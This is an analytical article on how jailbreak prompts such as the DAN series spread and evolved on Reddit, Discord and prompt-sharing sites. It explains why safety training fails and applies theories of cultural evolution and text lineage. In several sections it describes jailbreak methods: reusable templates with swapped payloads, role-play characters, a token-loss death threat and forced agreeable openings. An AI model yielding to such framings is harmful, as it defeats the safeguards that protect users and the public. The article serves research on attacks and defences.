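# How Jailbreak Prompts Spread and Evolve in Online Communities

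## What jailbreak prompts are and where people share them

A jailbreak prompt is text written to make an AI model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The name comes from iPhone owners who "jailbroke" their phones to install apps that Apple did not allow. The practice first reached a large public with ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Within a day, users had got round its restrictions and posted their prompts for others to try. When a prompt failed, people reworded it and posted the new version. Jailbreak prompts have spread this way ever since.

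### How a chatbot comes to refuse, and why wording can defeat it

A large language model is first trained to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text, including harmful material, and at that stage it will continue almost anything. Developers then use safety training to teach it to decline certain requests. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make the kinds of answers those people prefer more likely. When someone asks for bomb-making instructions, the preferred answer is a refusal. The training makes a harmful answer less likely, but it does not reliably erase the knowledge behind it.

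In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two reasons why such training fails. The first, which they call competing objectives, is that developers also train models to be helpful and follow instructions, and a prompt can make these goals conflict with refusing. One of their examples tells the model to begin its reply with a phrase of eager agreement. The model complies because the instruction looks harmless and training penalises refusing harmless instructions. After that opening, the model is unlikely to continue with a refusal.

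Their second reason is mismatched generalization. A model learns language from far more text than its safety training covers, so it can understand requests phrased in ways it never learnt to refuse. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends this idea to combined techniques, which may succeed together even if a model resists each one alone, because the combination is further from anything in the safety training. If so, someone may be able to make a working jailbreak by combining two prompts that failed separately.

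In all these cases, the underlying request stays the same and only its wrapping changes. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) treats jailbreaks as a failure of invariance and proposes training the model to refuse the wrapped request just as it refuses the plain one. This is difficult because the same request can be wrapped in a great many ways.

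Developers therefore add filters, which are programs separate from the model. An input filter checks the prompt before the model answers, and an output filter checks the answer as it appears and can stop it partway. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) uses the term defence-in-depth for this layering of safeguards, which limits the damage when any one of them fails.

Early filters did little to stop jailbreak prompts. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested three filters on jailbreak prompts collected from the web. The best one lowered the attack success rate (the share of forbidden requests that a model answers when a given jailbreak prompt is used) by about nine percentage points. The other two lowered it by three and two points.

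Newer filters do far better on a narrow range of topics. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe filters that the AI company Anthropic built to block questions about chemical weapons. The model refused over 95% of test jailbreaks with the filters, compared with 14% without them. A successor reads each answer together with the prompt that produced it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that it flags only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and that testers spent more than 1,700 hours on it without finding a prompt that drew full answers to all eight of their target questions, though they acknowledge that no defence is perfectly robust. These filters cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and were never meant to catch the swearing, slurs and conspiracy theories that early jailbreakers got ChatGPT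 to produce.

Another advantage of filters is that developers can retrain them much more often than the model itself. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) point out in *JailbreaksOverTime* that retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so its safety training often lags months behind the latest jailbreaks. A patch, meaning a developer's change that stops a known jailbreak from working, can be made to either the model or the filter, and users see only that their prompt has stopped working.

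### The reusable part and the payload

Many jailbreak attempts can be separated into a payload, which is the forbidden request itself, and the surrounding text that gets the model to answer it. Piet and colleagues write the whole as *e* ∥ *p*, an exploit *e* joined to a payload *p*. An exploit that works with many different payloads is a universal jailbreak. Prompts of this kind often circulate with a bracketed placeholder, which the user replaces with a request, changing nothing else.

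In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) took 78 prompts from a sharing site, inserted each of 40 forbidden questions into every one, and ran each combination five times on two OpenAI models, for a total of 31,200 queries. They could swap questions this way only because the prompts were separate from the requests, rather than having a request written into every line.

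The separation of template from payload also explains what people share. A prompt built around one request is useful only to someone who wants that one thing, while a template works equally well for someone who wants lock-picking instructions and someone who wants a phishing email. Thousands of strangers can use a template that took one person an evening of trial and error to write. People therefore share templates and mostly supply their own payloads. Archives of posted prompts reflect this. Piet and colleagues had to add payloads to some of the prompts they collected before they could use them as examples of attacks.

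They also believe that most jailbreaks in real use are universal. That may be right, but public archives are poor evidence for it, because someone whose prompt worked once in a private chat has no reason to post it. Such prompts would be missing from the archives however common they were.

Sharma and colleagues call a jailbreak prompt universal only if it reliably draws out detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a field. They invited 405 people to try to write one, with rewards of up to $15,000, and nobody's entry got answers to all ten test questions at even half the detail of an unguarded model. Forum users have no such test. They try a prompt on whatever they want and discuss in the comments whether it works, so a prompt can earn a reputation there that it would lose in laboratory testing.

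### Where people share them

Much of the early sharing took place on public forums, especially Reddit. People posted many jailbreak prompts on the general forum r/ChatGPT, and the specialised r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which Reddit has since banned, gained 12,800 members in its first six months. People also shared prompts on Discord, a chat platform made up of separate servers that users join through an invitation link. Shen and colleagues found that some posters there asked others not to share their prompts on public sites, for fear of detection.

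Prompt-sharing websites work more like catalogues. Alex Albert, a computer science student, set up one of the first, Jailbreak Chat, in early 2023. According to *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023), Albert stocked it with prompts he wrote and prompts from Reddit and other forums, and visitors could add prompts, try them and vote on how well they worked. The page listed the prompts with the most net votes first. Votes are therefore an imperfect measure of quality, because prompts near the top get more readers and so more chances to win votes. FlowGPT, a larger site, hosts all kinds of prompts and lets users tag some as jailbreaks.

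People also post prompts on their own social media accounts, where they reach readers who have never visited a jailbreak forum. Groups on messaging apps such as Telegram work much like Discord servers and are as hard for researchers to observe. The last kind of place is the criminal market, where some sellers offer services that depend on jailbreaking public models.

### The first versions of DAN

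"Do Anything Now", or DAN, is the best-known early example of a prompt that many people copied and reworked, but other jailbreaks came before it. *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features*, posted on the forum LessWrong about a week after ChatGPT's release, collected methods already in circulation and retested them. One method was to tell the chatbot to switch to an unsafe mode. This had worked on 4 December 2022, but by the time of the post the chatbot refused the same request.

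DAN was created by a 22-year-old college student named Walker, who posted on Reddit as walkerspider. Getahun (2023), in *Breaking ChatGPT*, reports that Walker had the idea while scrolling through r/ChatGPT, where others were already making "evil" versions of the chatbot, and that he spent about an hour and a half testing the prompt. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) mentions other Reddit posts that inspired it, including some that had ChatGPT speak as a teenage "mean girl". Walker's prompt asked ChatGPT to play a character free of its usual rules and to answer both as itself and as that character. It also gave the user a phrase for bringing the character back when ChatGPT slipped out of the role.

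Sources disagree about who deserves credit for the prompt. Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of internet culture, attributes the first guide, dated 15 December 2022, to a user called Seabout. But a news report quoted on Slashdot describes an exchange between Walker and the chatbot in which the chatbot gives the date as 14 December. The opening of the prompt is nearly word for word the same in both accounts, so Seabout most likely passed on Walker's text.

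Within days, some users found that the prompt no longer worked on certain subjects, including covid-19, and suspected that OpenAI had intervened. The company declined to comment to The Washington Post, though its technology chief, Mira Murati, had said in December that it was updating the model every week. The suspicion was reasonable, but a chatbot can also answer the same prompt differently from one attempt to the next, so a single failed attempt was not enough to show that OpenAI had changed the model.

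Users rewrote the DAN prompt and numbered the new versions. Know Your Meme dates DAN 2.0 to 16 December 2022. DAN 2.5's author was among those who noticed that certain words in the prompt, such as "inappropriate", tended to make ChatGPT break character. DAN 3.0, by David Blunk, followed on 9 January 2023. By early February, asking ChatGPT to pretend was no longer enough to get around its restrictions.

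DAN 5.0, posted on 4 February by a user called SessionGloomy, added a game in which the character began with 35 tokens and lost four for every refusal. The prompt threatened the character with death when the tokens ran out. No user can switch ChatGPT off, but many people reported that the threat worked. This version went viral, and one Twitter post about it drew almost 7,300 likes in a day. SessionGloomy told Getahun that part of the fun was seeing how popular the post would get compared with other DAN makers' posts.

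Even so, the DAN prompt didn't always work. Reporters for Vice got ChatGPT to play DAN around this time, but it still refused their harsher requests while in character.

DAN prompts branched into several variants, although the version numbers suggest that each prompt replaced the one before. DAN 6.0 and SAM, or "Simple DAN", both appeared on 7 February. Futurism's *DAN vs ChatGPT* describes SAM as only a few lines long. Other users kept the idea but renamed the character, calling it PACO or Based, for example. Users on r/ChatGPT wondered whether the model had learnt to react to the word "DAN" itself.

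Liu and colleagues measured how four of the numbered versions performed, in 200 attempts each:

| Version | Successes out of 200 |
|---|---|
| DAN 5.0 | 93 |
| DAN 7.0 | 196 |
| DAN 8.6 | 197 |
| DAN 9.0 | 200 |

The gap between DAN 5.0 and DAN 9.0 is wider than their overall success rates suggest, because two of the eight categories of forbidden question were not restricted, and every prompt succeeded on them every time. Those categories account for 50 of each version's successes. On the other 150 attempts, DAN 5.0 succeeded 43 times and DAN 9.0 succeeded every time.

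The table does not necessarily show that the prompts steadily improved. The experiment took place in spring 2023, when OpenAI had already had time to respond to the older prompts, and Liu and colleagues attribute the weakness of the earlier versions to this. DAN 5.0 may have worked about as well in its first week as DAN 9.0 did later. The dates in their paper cannot resolve this, because they are probably the dates on which Jailbreak Chat listed the prompts. Versions 5.0, 7.0 and 8.6 are all dated 25 February, three weeks after DAN 5.0 appeared on Reddit.

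### The questions

DAN raises questions that recur throughout the subject. The first is about variation, or how new versions appear. Walker borrowed an idea, the maker of DAN 2.5 watched for troublesome words, and SessionGloomy added a new device. Which of these is typical, and how much variation comes from copying errors?

Selection occurs when some versions of a prompt are copied more than others because of their properties. DAN 5.0 may have spread because it worked, because its threat made a good story, or because a popular account happened to post it. If chance copying alone can make a prompt that successful, developers can infer little about a prompt's danger from its popularity. It is also unclear whether any version ever reaches fixation, meaning that it displaces all its rivals, or whether patches and new models keep making the existing versions obsolete first. For developers, the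 practical question is whether they can predict which prompts will spread, or disrupt the spread once it has begun.

The evidence includes theories of cultural transmission, studies of other copied texts such as memes and malware, archives of posted prompts, and logs of real chatbot conversations. Researchers have also interviewed and surveyed jailbreakers, followed criminal forums, documented individual cases, and tested the detectors meant to catch these prompts.

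## What theories of cultural transmission predict

Since the 1970s, anthropologists and biologists have argued over why some songs, tools, pottery styles and first names spread while others disappear. Their theories make different predictions about what an archive of jailbreak prompts should contain. They did not develop these theories to explain jailbreaks, so applying them here takes some inference.

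The theories share an approach called population thinking. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) describes it as treating culture as a population of items of different types and asking how the frequency of each type changes. For jailbreaks, the items are the copies in circulation, and the types are prompt families, groups of prompts worded so similarly that people presumably copied them from one another.

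Variation can come from copying errors, deliberate edits or combining old versions. If people copy without regard to a version's properties, there is no selection, but popularity still changes by chance, which is called random drift.

### Memes and exact copying

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Dawkins coined the word "meme" for a unit of culture that spreads by imitation, such as a tune, a catchphrase or a way of building arches. He argued that genes matter in evolution because they are replicators, things that make copies of themselves, and that memes are replicators too. Successful replicators last a long time, produce many copies and copy accurately. Dawkins thought the number of copies mattered much more than how long any single copy survived, and suggested measuring it for a tune by counting the people who whistle it in the street. Memes compete mainly for people's time and attention.

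Dawkins admitted he was on "shaky ground" about how accurately memes are copied. People usually change an idea when they pass it on, so memes seem to mutate constantly and blend into one another. This problem mostly doesn't apply to jailbreak prompts, because forum users copy and paste them, which preserves every word and typing mistake.

It is less clear how much text makes up one meme. Dawkins counted a phrase from a symphony as a separate meme once people copied it apart from the rest. By that test, DAN is several memes, because the token game appeared about seven weeks after the character, and some users kept the character but changed its name.

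If memetics, the theory built on this idea, describes jailbreaks well, an archive of prompts should contain clusters of nearly identical text. Later copies should also repeat accidental features of earlier ones, such as a misspelling that doesn't help the prompt work. New versions should come from small changes to old prompts or combinations of their parts. Dawkins gives the example of the saddleback, a New Zealand bird whose young males learn songs from their neighbours. New songs appeared when a bird changed some notes or combined parts of existing songs. An archive in which prompts shared ideas but hardly any wording would count against the theory.

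Memetics implies little about whether popular prompts work, because a prompt that usually fails can still spread widely if it makes an entertaining screenshot.

### Copies that people rebuild

The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubts that copying explains much of culture. In *Cultural Attractors* (2011), he asks why "Little Red Riding Hood" has stayed recognisable for centuries although almost every teller changes it. If the changes went in all directions, they should have added up until the story disappeared. Sperber argues that they tend towards certain forms, which he calls attractors. Someone who heard only a version that ends with the wolf eating the girl might never retell it, which would be selection, or might add a happy ending, which would be attraction.

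Claidière and colleagues show that attraction can change a population even when no version is better at reproducing itself. They imagine an English-speaking community that has borrowed the Latin word "data". Its two pronunciations reproduce themselves equally well, but people who hear "dar-ta" often end up saying "day-ta", which fits English better, and the reverse is rare. Starting from a frequency of one in a thousand, "day-ta" reaches 86% after 40 steps and stays there. "Dar-ta" remains at 14%, so even a strong attractor need not eliminate the other version.

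Sperber thinks that efficiency is a powerful attractor for techniques. Stone Age hunters copied their elders' bows only because they wanted to shoot well, and their bows came out alike because there are few good ways to make one. Jailbreakers also want a result, and they can test each change within seconds. If certain kinds of prompt work on a chatbot, people who have never seen each other's work should arrive at similar ones.

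Sperber's account predicts that edits will mostly change prompts in the same few ways, and that similar prompts will appear without shared wording. It also suggests that patching a model could change which kinds of prompts people converge on, because it changes which ones work. Edits that changed prompts in many unrelated ways would be evidence against the account, as would similarities that disappeared once researchers excluded pasted text.

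The early history of DAN fits both accounts. The "evil" chatbots that preceded Walker's prompt look like convergence on a familiar kind of character, although Walker got the idea from the same forum. Seabout's guide, however, has near-identical wording that suggests a pasted copy.

### How deep the disagreement goes

Sperber's earlier chapter, *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), argues that one item can closely resemble another, and even be caused by it, without inheriting its form from it. Claidière and colleagues give the example of contagious laughter, in which hearing someone laugh sets off a laugh that the listener already knew how to produce. Similarly, a DAN post might lead a reader to write a role-play jailbreak from scratch, causing the new prompt but supplying little of its text.

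Supporters of memetics have replied to this objection. Boudry (2018), in *Replicate After Reading*, calls it the most important one facing the replication model and defends a notion of replication based on information, in which the physical process of copying matters less than whether the information gets through. Blackmore, in *The meme's eye view*, treats it as an empirical question which kinds of social learning keep a behaviour intact over several generations of copying, so that selection can act on it.

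The gap between Sperber's school and most other researchers of cultural evolution is smaller. Scott-Phillips notes that both sides accept that people reconstruct what they learn. They disagree about whether a theory can safely leave out this reconstruction.

Jailbreak prompts are a poor test of the general dispute because Sperber sets aside printing and internet forwarding, where copying is exact. They do allow a narrower comparison, since an archive of posts can show how often people paste a prompt unchanged or rewrite it. The more often they paste, the better memetics should fit. Claidière and colleagues expect the balance between copying and rewriting to depend on the copier's purpose. A child learning to tie shoes does well to imitate closely, while an experienced cook adapts a new recipe from the start. By analogy, newcomers to jailbreaking would paste prompts unchanged, while experienced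 users would edit them.

### What and whom people copy

A transmission bias is a systematic tendency in what or whom people copy. Much of the theory goes back to Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's 1981 book *Cultural Transmission and Evolution*, which applied mathematical models to culture. The book distinguishes learning from parents, from peers and from teachers, and shows that whom people learn from affects how fast culture changes and how much it varies within and between groups.

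Jailbreaks pass almost entirely between peers, so new versions can spread in days rather than over generations. Online communities with little contact, such as an invitation-only Discord server and a public Reddit forum, should circulate different mixtures of prompts. If researchers found the same mixture in both, the most likely explanation would be that members carry prompts from one to the other.

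In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled several ways in which people's choices shape culture. Each gives a different prediction for jailbreaks:

| Process | What people do | What should happen with jailbreaks | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided variation | Change what they learnt after trying it, then pass on the new version | Edits raise a prompt's success rate more often than they lower it | Edits harm as often as they help |
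| Direct bias | Choose a version for its own properties | Prompts that work better gain copies faster, and lose them after a patch | Success rate has no relation to later copying |
| Frequency-dependent bias | Follow the majority, in its conformist form | Popular prompts win more than their existing share of new copies | New copies are proportional to existing share |
| Indirect bias | Copy people who have some other attractive quality, such as prestige | The same text spreads further from a well-known account | The poster's standing makes no difference |

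These predictions are hard to test separately. Jailbreak Chat ranked prompts by votes, so a visitor who tried the top prompt only to find one that worked would have added to its lead without any wish to conform. The archive would look the same if visitors had been following the crowd.

One relevant study has tested whether prestige helps memes spread on ordinary forums. In *Impact of Status and Meme Content on the Spread of Memes*, Mazambani, Carlson and colleagues (2015) tracked 100 phrases and names that were popular on Google, such as "twerk", through about 3.75 million posts on four forums. They ranked members' status by how many posts they wrote and how many replies their threads received. Memes from low-status members spread faster than those from high-status members, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Memes that matched a forum's theme also spread more.

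This finding is evidence against a simple prestige rule, though activity is a rough measure of prestige. The study also concerned words that people mention in conversation. Someone choosing a jailbreak wants a prompt that works, and may rely more on a poster's reputation when testing several would take an evening.

In *Not By Genes Alone*, Richerson and Boyd (2005) warned against expecting one process to explain everything. They wrote that they had "no idea" how many kinds of prestige-based imitation there might be, that several forces usually act on a piece of culture at once, often in different directions, and that researchers had measured the strength of these forces in very few cases. The table is therefore better read as a list of things to measure than as a set of rival theories.

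### Popularity by chance

Under all of these biases, people have reasons for copying one version over another. *Random drift and culture change* (Bentley, Hahn and Shennan, 2004) models what happens when they have none. The model contains a fixed number of individuals, *N*, each with one variant, such as a first name, and no variant is better than any other. At every step, *N* new individuals replace the old ones. Each new individual either copies someone from the previous step at random or, with a small probability *μ*, invents a new variant.

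The model still produces a few huge successes. The number of copies per variant approximately follows a power law, in which the proportion of variants with popularity *v* is

*P*(*v*) = *C* / *v*^*α*

where *C* and *α* are constants. Most variants stay rare, while a very few become thousands of times more popular than the rest. Popular variants keep getting copies because there are more of them to copy, and early luck decides which ones become popular. It is therefore impossible to predict the winners, even though the overall shape is predictable. That shape depends on *N* multiplied by *μ*, which is roughly the number of new variants that appear at each step.

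Bentley and colleagues compared the model with three sets of data. It fitted American first names well in a 1990 census sample of 6.3 million people. It also fitted the motifs on pottery from farming settlements of about 5300 to 4850 BC in a German valley. The fit was poorer for citations of American patents, which followed a power law only above about ten citations, with a curve too steep for the simulation to reproduce. Patent law requires applicants to cite relevant patents, which may explain the difference.

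For jailbreaks, random drift predicts a few very popular prompts and a long tail of obscure ones, with no relation between popularity and success rate. Two communities that rarely exchanged prompts would end up with different favourites. It would count against the theory if the same prompt repeatedly became popular in unconnected communities, or if success rates measured early on predicted later copying. Uneven popularity alone would not distinguish drift from selection, because selection can produce it too.

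The pottery shows how weak that kind of evidence is. Kandler and Shennan (2013) re-examined early Neolithic pottery decoration in Central Europe and concluded that neutral evolution, meaning drift without selection, did not adequately describe how the frequencies of decorations changed over time. Stephen Shennan was an author of both papers.

Patches also make selection harder to detect. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that selection in a fluctuating environment can be indistinguishable from drift, because the variant that does well under one set of conditions may do badly under the next. Patches made ChatGPT such an environment in early 2023. If a prompt worked well in January and hardly at all in March, researchers could learn little about why people copied it from its average success over the two months. They would need to compare copying with success week by week and know when the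 patches came.

Drift and selection can also operate at different stages. Bentley and colleagues point out that the variants in use may be neutral even if other possible variants would not be. Jailbreakers might discard every prompt that fails, then choose at random among those that work about equally well. Chance would then determine which of the working prompts became popular.

### The Price equation

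The theories disagree partly about when change happens: when people decide what to copy, or while they are making the copy. An equation that George Price developed in biology separates the two. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, applies it to culture. It can be written as

*w̄* Δ*z̄* = cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

Here *z* is any measurable trait of a prompt, such as its length, and *w* is the number of copies people make of that prompt. A bar marks an average, so Δ*z̄* is the change in the trait's average value from one round of prompts to the next, and *w̄* is the average number of copies per prompt.

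The covariance, cov(*w*, *z*), measures change from selective copying. It is positive if longer prompts are copied more, negative if shorter ones are, and zero if length makes no difference. The other term, E(*w* Δ*z*), measures change made during copying. For each prompt, Δ*z* is the average difference in length between the copies and their original. The equation multiplies this by the number of copies and averages over all the originals, so edits to frequently copied prompts count for more.

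Suppose a forum has two prompts, one of 400 words and one of 200. Three people copy the long prompt and one copies the short one, and each cuts 80 words. The copies are 320, 320, 320 and 120 words long, so the average falls from 300 words to 270. Selective copying alone would have raised the average by 50 words, because most people chose the long prompt, but the cuts lowered it by 80. Someone who saw only the averages might wrongly conclude that users preferred short prompts.

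Nettle found the same effect in simulations of 1,000 singers over 20 generations, each singer learning from five people in the generation before. In one simulation, people preferred to learn from those who sang simpler songs. In another, they chose teachers at random but simplified what they learnt. In a third, singers with complicated songs attracted more learners, who failed to reproduce all the complications. Songs became simpler at almost the same rate in all three.

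A run of improving DAN versions is therefore poor evidence of selection. DAN 9.0 may have done better than DAN 5.0 because users copied the best of many variants, or because each new author fixed the previous version's faults. In the equation, attraction and guided variation count as change made during copying. Direct, conformist and prestige bias count as selective copying, which the covariance measures, provided that the trait is correlated with whatever people are choosing by. Under pure drift, the covariance averages zero over many rounds, although chance can make it positive or negative in any one round.

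Experiments can separate selection from change during copying. Nettle describes one in which Eriksson and Coultas recorded which stories people chose to read and how they changed the stories they passed on. Both the choices and the changes favoured disgusting content. In other experiments, each participant reproduces what the previous one produced, so every version has exactly one successor and selection is impossible. Even so, regular patterns of language and rhythm emerge within a few steps. Nettle takes this as a sign that change during copying may shape culture more than selection does.

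The equation describes a change that has already happened and cannot forecast the next one. Applying it also requires knowing which prompt each person copied. Forum posts seldom include this information, so researchers have to reconstruct the prompts' lineages from their text.

### A worked example of copying and patching

A small model shows how success, popularity and patches can interact. It is purely illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Two prompt families compete, and in each round a family's next share of all copies follows the rule

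next share ∝ (current share)^*a* × success rate

The two results are then rescaled so that the shares add up to one. With *a* = 1, users come across prompts in proportion to their popularity and copy them in proportion to how well they work. Claidière and colleagues give a formula of the same form for ordinary selection among replicators. With *a* = 2, popular prompts get an extra advantage, as they would among conformists or on a website that lists the most popular prompts first.

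Family A begins with a share of 0.8 and a success rate of 0.6, and family B begins with a share of 0.2 and a success rate of 0.9. In the first round with *a* = 1, A scores 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and B scores 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so B's new share is 0.18 ÷ (0.48 + 0.18), or about 0.27. The table shows B's share in later rounds, and what happens if a patch cuts A's success rate to 0.1 before the first round.

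| Round | No patch, *a* = 1 | No patch, *a* = 2 | A patched, *a* = 1 | A patched, *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.46 | below 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.56 | below 0.01 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

Without a patch and with *a* = 1, the ratio of B to A grows 1.5-fold each round, because 0.9 is 1.5 times 0.6, and B's share passes half in round four. With *a* = 2, B, the better prompt, loses. A's share rises from 0.8 to 0.91 in one round and keeps rising. B would have won only if its starting share had been above 0.4. A prompt that becomes popular first can therefore keep out a better one.

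A patch to A reverses this. B takes the lead at once with *a* = 1, and in the second round with *a* = 2. With *a* = 2, the timing of the patch matters a good deal, because B then needs a share above 0.1 to win. It has 0.2 at the start, but if the patch comes one round later, B has already fallen to 0.09 and continues to decline. The community would then go on copying A, even though it works only one time in ten. Real users would probably give up on A sooner, though a website that never removed old votes could keep it at the top of its list for some time.

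Fixation also seems unlikely in the model if developers patch whichever prompt is most popular. With *a* = 1 and no patches, B would gradually displace A, but it would not reach 95% of copies until round eleven. It would have been the most popular prompt since round four, so developers would be more likely to notice it than any other. If they patched it before round eleven, A or a new prompt would start to gain, and would become the next target once it took the lead.

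This argument fails if copying is much faster than patching, or if nobody patches, as when people run a language model on their own computers and never update it. If a patch stopped every known family at once, the next working prompt might briefly have no competitors. The model also leaves out new versions and chance. In a real community, a family with 1% of copies could easily vanish before a patch allowed it to spread.

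### Prompts are designed

Describing jailbreak prompts as evolving may seem misleading, because people design the variants on purpose, as SessionGloomy did with the token game. Genetic mutations, by contrast, are random with respect to what an organism needs.

The usual argument is that selection can act on designed prompts as well as accidental variants, because it needs only variation, unequal copying, and copies that resemble their originals. If users have ten carefully designed prompts and mostly copy the two that work, those two will become more common. Selection also complements design, because designers cannot be sure what will succeed. Walker spent an hour and a half testing the first DAN prompt, and people went on rewriting it for months. Claidière and colleagues note that models of cultural evolution have long allowed for purposeful variation.

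The reply shows that selection can act on designed prompts, but leaves open how much of their improvement it explains. More of the change happens during writing when the designers are better. If every new author improved on the last version and readers copied at random, prompts would get steadily better without selection. Nettle compares this kind of change to the theory of Lamarck, who thought that organisms varied in the directions they needed. He prefers to keep "Darwinian" for cases where selection causes most of the change.

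Nettle also raises the problem that people influence one another in both directions. If one person posts a prompt, others suggest changes in the comments, and the first person revises it, it makes little sense to call one of them the ancestor and the others descendants. Treating posts rather than people as ancestors and descendants partly solves this, since a later post cannot influence an earlier one. But someone who has read fifty jailbreaks and writes a new one from memory may have drawn a little from each, and the idea of descent is of little use for a prompt with so many sources. It works best when people paste an existing prompt and make small edits, because most of the text then comes from one or two earlier posts.

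## How memes and malware have been traced through their copies

Scholars of old manuscripts have worked for two centuries on how to tell which earlier text someone copied. When a scribe made a mistake, later scribes who copied that manuscript tended to repeat it, so manuscripts that share mistakes probably share a source. Howe and Windram (2011), in *Phylomemetics*, date the first published family tree of manuscripts to 1827, when two scholars drew one for a group of medieval Swedish legal texts.

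Scholars now often trace copied texts with computer programs that biologists developed for DNA. To test the method, researchers had volunteers copy a text by hand in a fixed order, then ran the analysis without using that order. The resulting family trees generally matched the actual order of copying.

### Rebuilding a lineage step by step

A simple method for dated material is SeqTrack, which *Spatiotemporal dynamics in the early stages of the 2009 A/H1N1 influenza pandemic* applies to strains of flu. It assumes that every strain has exactly one ancestor, that ancestors come first, and that a similar strain is a more likely ancestor than a dissimilar one. The same rules work for text. Suppose four people post these invented sentences:

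| Version | Posted | Text |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 March | Bring a cake to the party on Friday |
| B | 3 March | Bring a lemmon cake to the party on Friday |
| C | 6 March | Bring a lemmon cake to the picnic on Friday |
| D | 9 March | Bring a cake to the party on Friday please |

The first step is to measure how much the two sentences in each pair differ. One measure is edit distance, here the fewest word additions and deletions needed to turn one sentence into the other. Replacing "party" with "picnic" counts as two edits, one deletion and one addition.

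| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The second step links each sentence to the closest earlier one. B can only come from A. C differs from B by two words and from A by three, so it probably came from B. The misspelt "lemmon" makes this more likely, because two people would rarely make that mistake independently. D is closest to A, even though B and C are more recent. The lineage is A → B → C, with a branch A → D.

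The last step is to check the tree against the dates, which is a real test only if the links were chosen without them. When the dates are ignored, the links that connect all four sentences with the fewest changes are A–B, A–D and B–C, which take four changes in total. These are the same links as before, but they have no direction. If A is the original, B should be older than C, and it is. If C had appeared on 2 March, the check would have failed, perhaps because B's author had shared B privately before posting it.

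Dates matter because wording alone reveals little about which version came first. In *On the Reconstruction of Text Phylogeny Trees*, Marmerola, Oikawa and colleagues (2016) tested several methods on the revision histories of Wikipedia articles, where the true order is known. Using only wording, their best method found about 88% of the links between versions, but it got the direction right for fewer than half of them and almost never identified the original. This was partly because the method assumed that versions branch evenly around the original, whereas many Wikipedia histories are a single line. A classifier trained to recognise originals picked the right one about half the time.

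### Copied status updates on Facebook

Adamic, Lento and colleagues (2014) did the largest study of this kind for ordinary text, *Information Evolution in Social Networks*. They followed 4,087 memes through more than 460 million copies posted on Facebook, mostly between April 2009 and October 2011. The memes were chain letters, jokes, warnings and political statements, and nearly all asked readers to repost them. Facebook had no share button for status updates at the time, so people had to paste or retype the text.

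For each post, the researchers looked at earlier posts of the same meme by the poster's friends. They took the one with the closest wording as the source and used posting times to break ties. This gives a cautious estimate of how much people changed the text, because it always assumes the smallest edit.

One meme began "No one should die because they cannot afford health care", and people copied one version more than 470,000 times. About 89% of the meme's copies were exact, and 11% introduced a change. In a sample of memes with long chains of copies, the text drifted further from the original with each step.

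A few memes changed in more than half of their copies because people were asked to add something, such as their children's birth weights. Users also add their own requests to jailbreak templates, so researchers have to remove those requests before counting changes. Otherwise, they will count one template with fifty different requests as fifty versions.

**How popularity was distributed.** Most versions stayed rare and a few became enormous. Adamic and colleagues explain this with the Yule process, a model that starts with a single version. Every existing copy is equally likely to be copied next, and each new copy has a fixed probability of containing a change. When changes are rare, the proportion of versions that end up with exactly *y* copies is

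*P*(*y*) = 1 / (*y*(*y* + 1))

Half of all versions then have only one copy, one in a hundred reaches 100 copies, and one in a thousand reaches 1,000. For large numbers of copies, this distribution is a power law with an exponent of 2. Of the 123 memes with over 100,000 versions each, 121 fitted a power law, with an average exponent of 2.01.

In the Yule process, as in the random drift model, no version is better than another, but selection could produce a similar curve. Adamic and colleagues therefore tested a second prediction, that memes which change more often should have copies spread more evenly across their versions. The correlation between the rate of change and inequality was −0.97 for memes that spread almost entirely between friends. It weakened to −0.60 for memes that people more often found elsewhere, because it was harder to tell which posts were altered copies. Jailbreak prompts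 move between Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing sites, so this problem would be serious for them too.

Some changes in wording helped memes spread. Versions containing "please post this as" had on average 2.6 times as many copies as other versions of the same meme, and "paste if you agree" had a similar advantage. Another successful addition was a claim that most readers would not repost the message but a better few would. Versions with this pattern averaged 11 copies, compared with 7 overall. Successful phrases could also move between unrelated texts. In 102 of the 144 memes where this pattern appeared, the person who introduced it had already used it in another meme or had a friend who had.

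Versions with copying errors were usually less popular. Some people accidentally copied the words on Facebook's buttons along with the message, and these versions were about a quarter as popular as the others. Misspellings were weakly associated with lower popularity. These are only correlations, and a version may also have done well because of who posted it.

The memes did not settle on one best version. People copying them altered popular and unpopular versions at the same rate, which stayed constant over time. Different groups preferred different versions. The health care meme began among liberals, but conservatives spread versions that criticised government health care, and a version joking about beer appealed to both.

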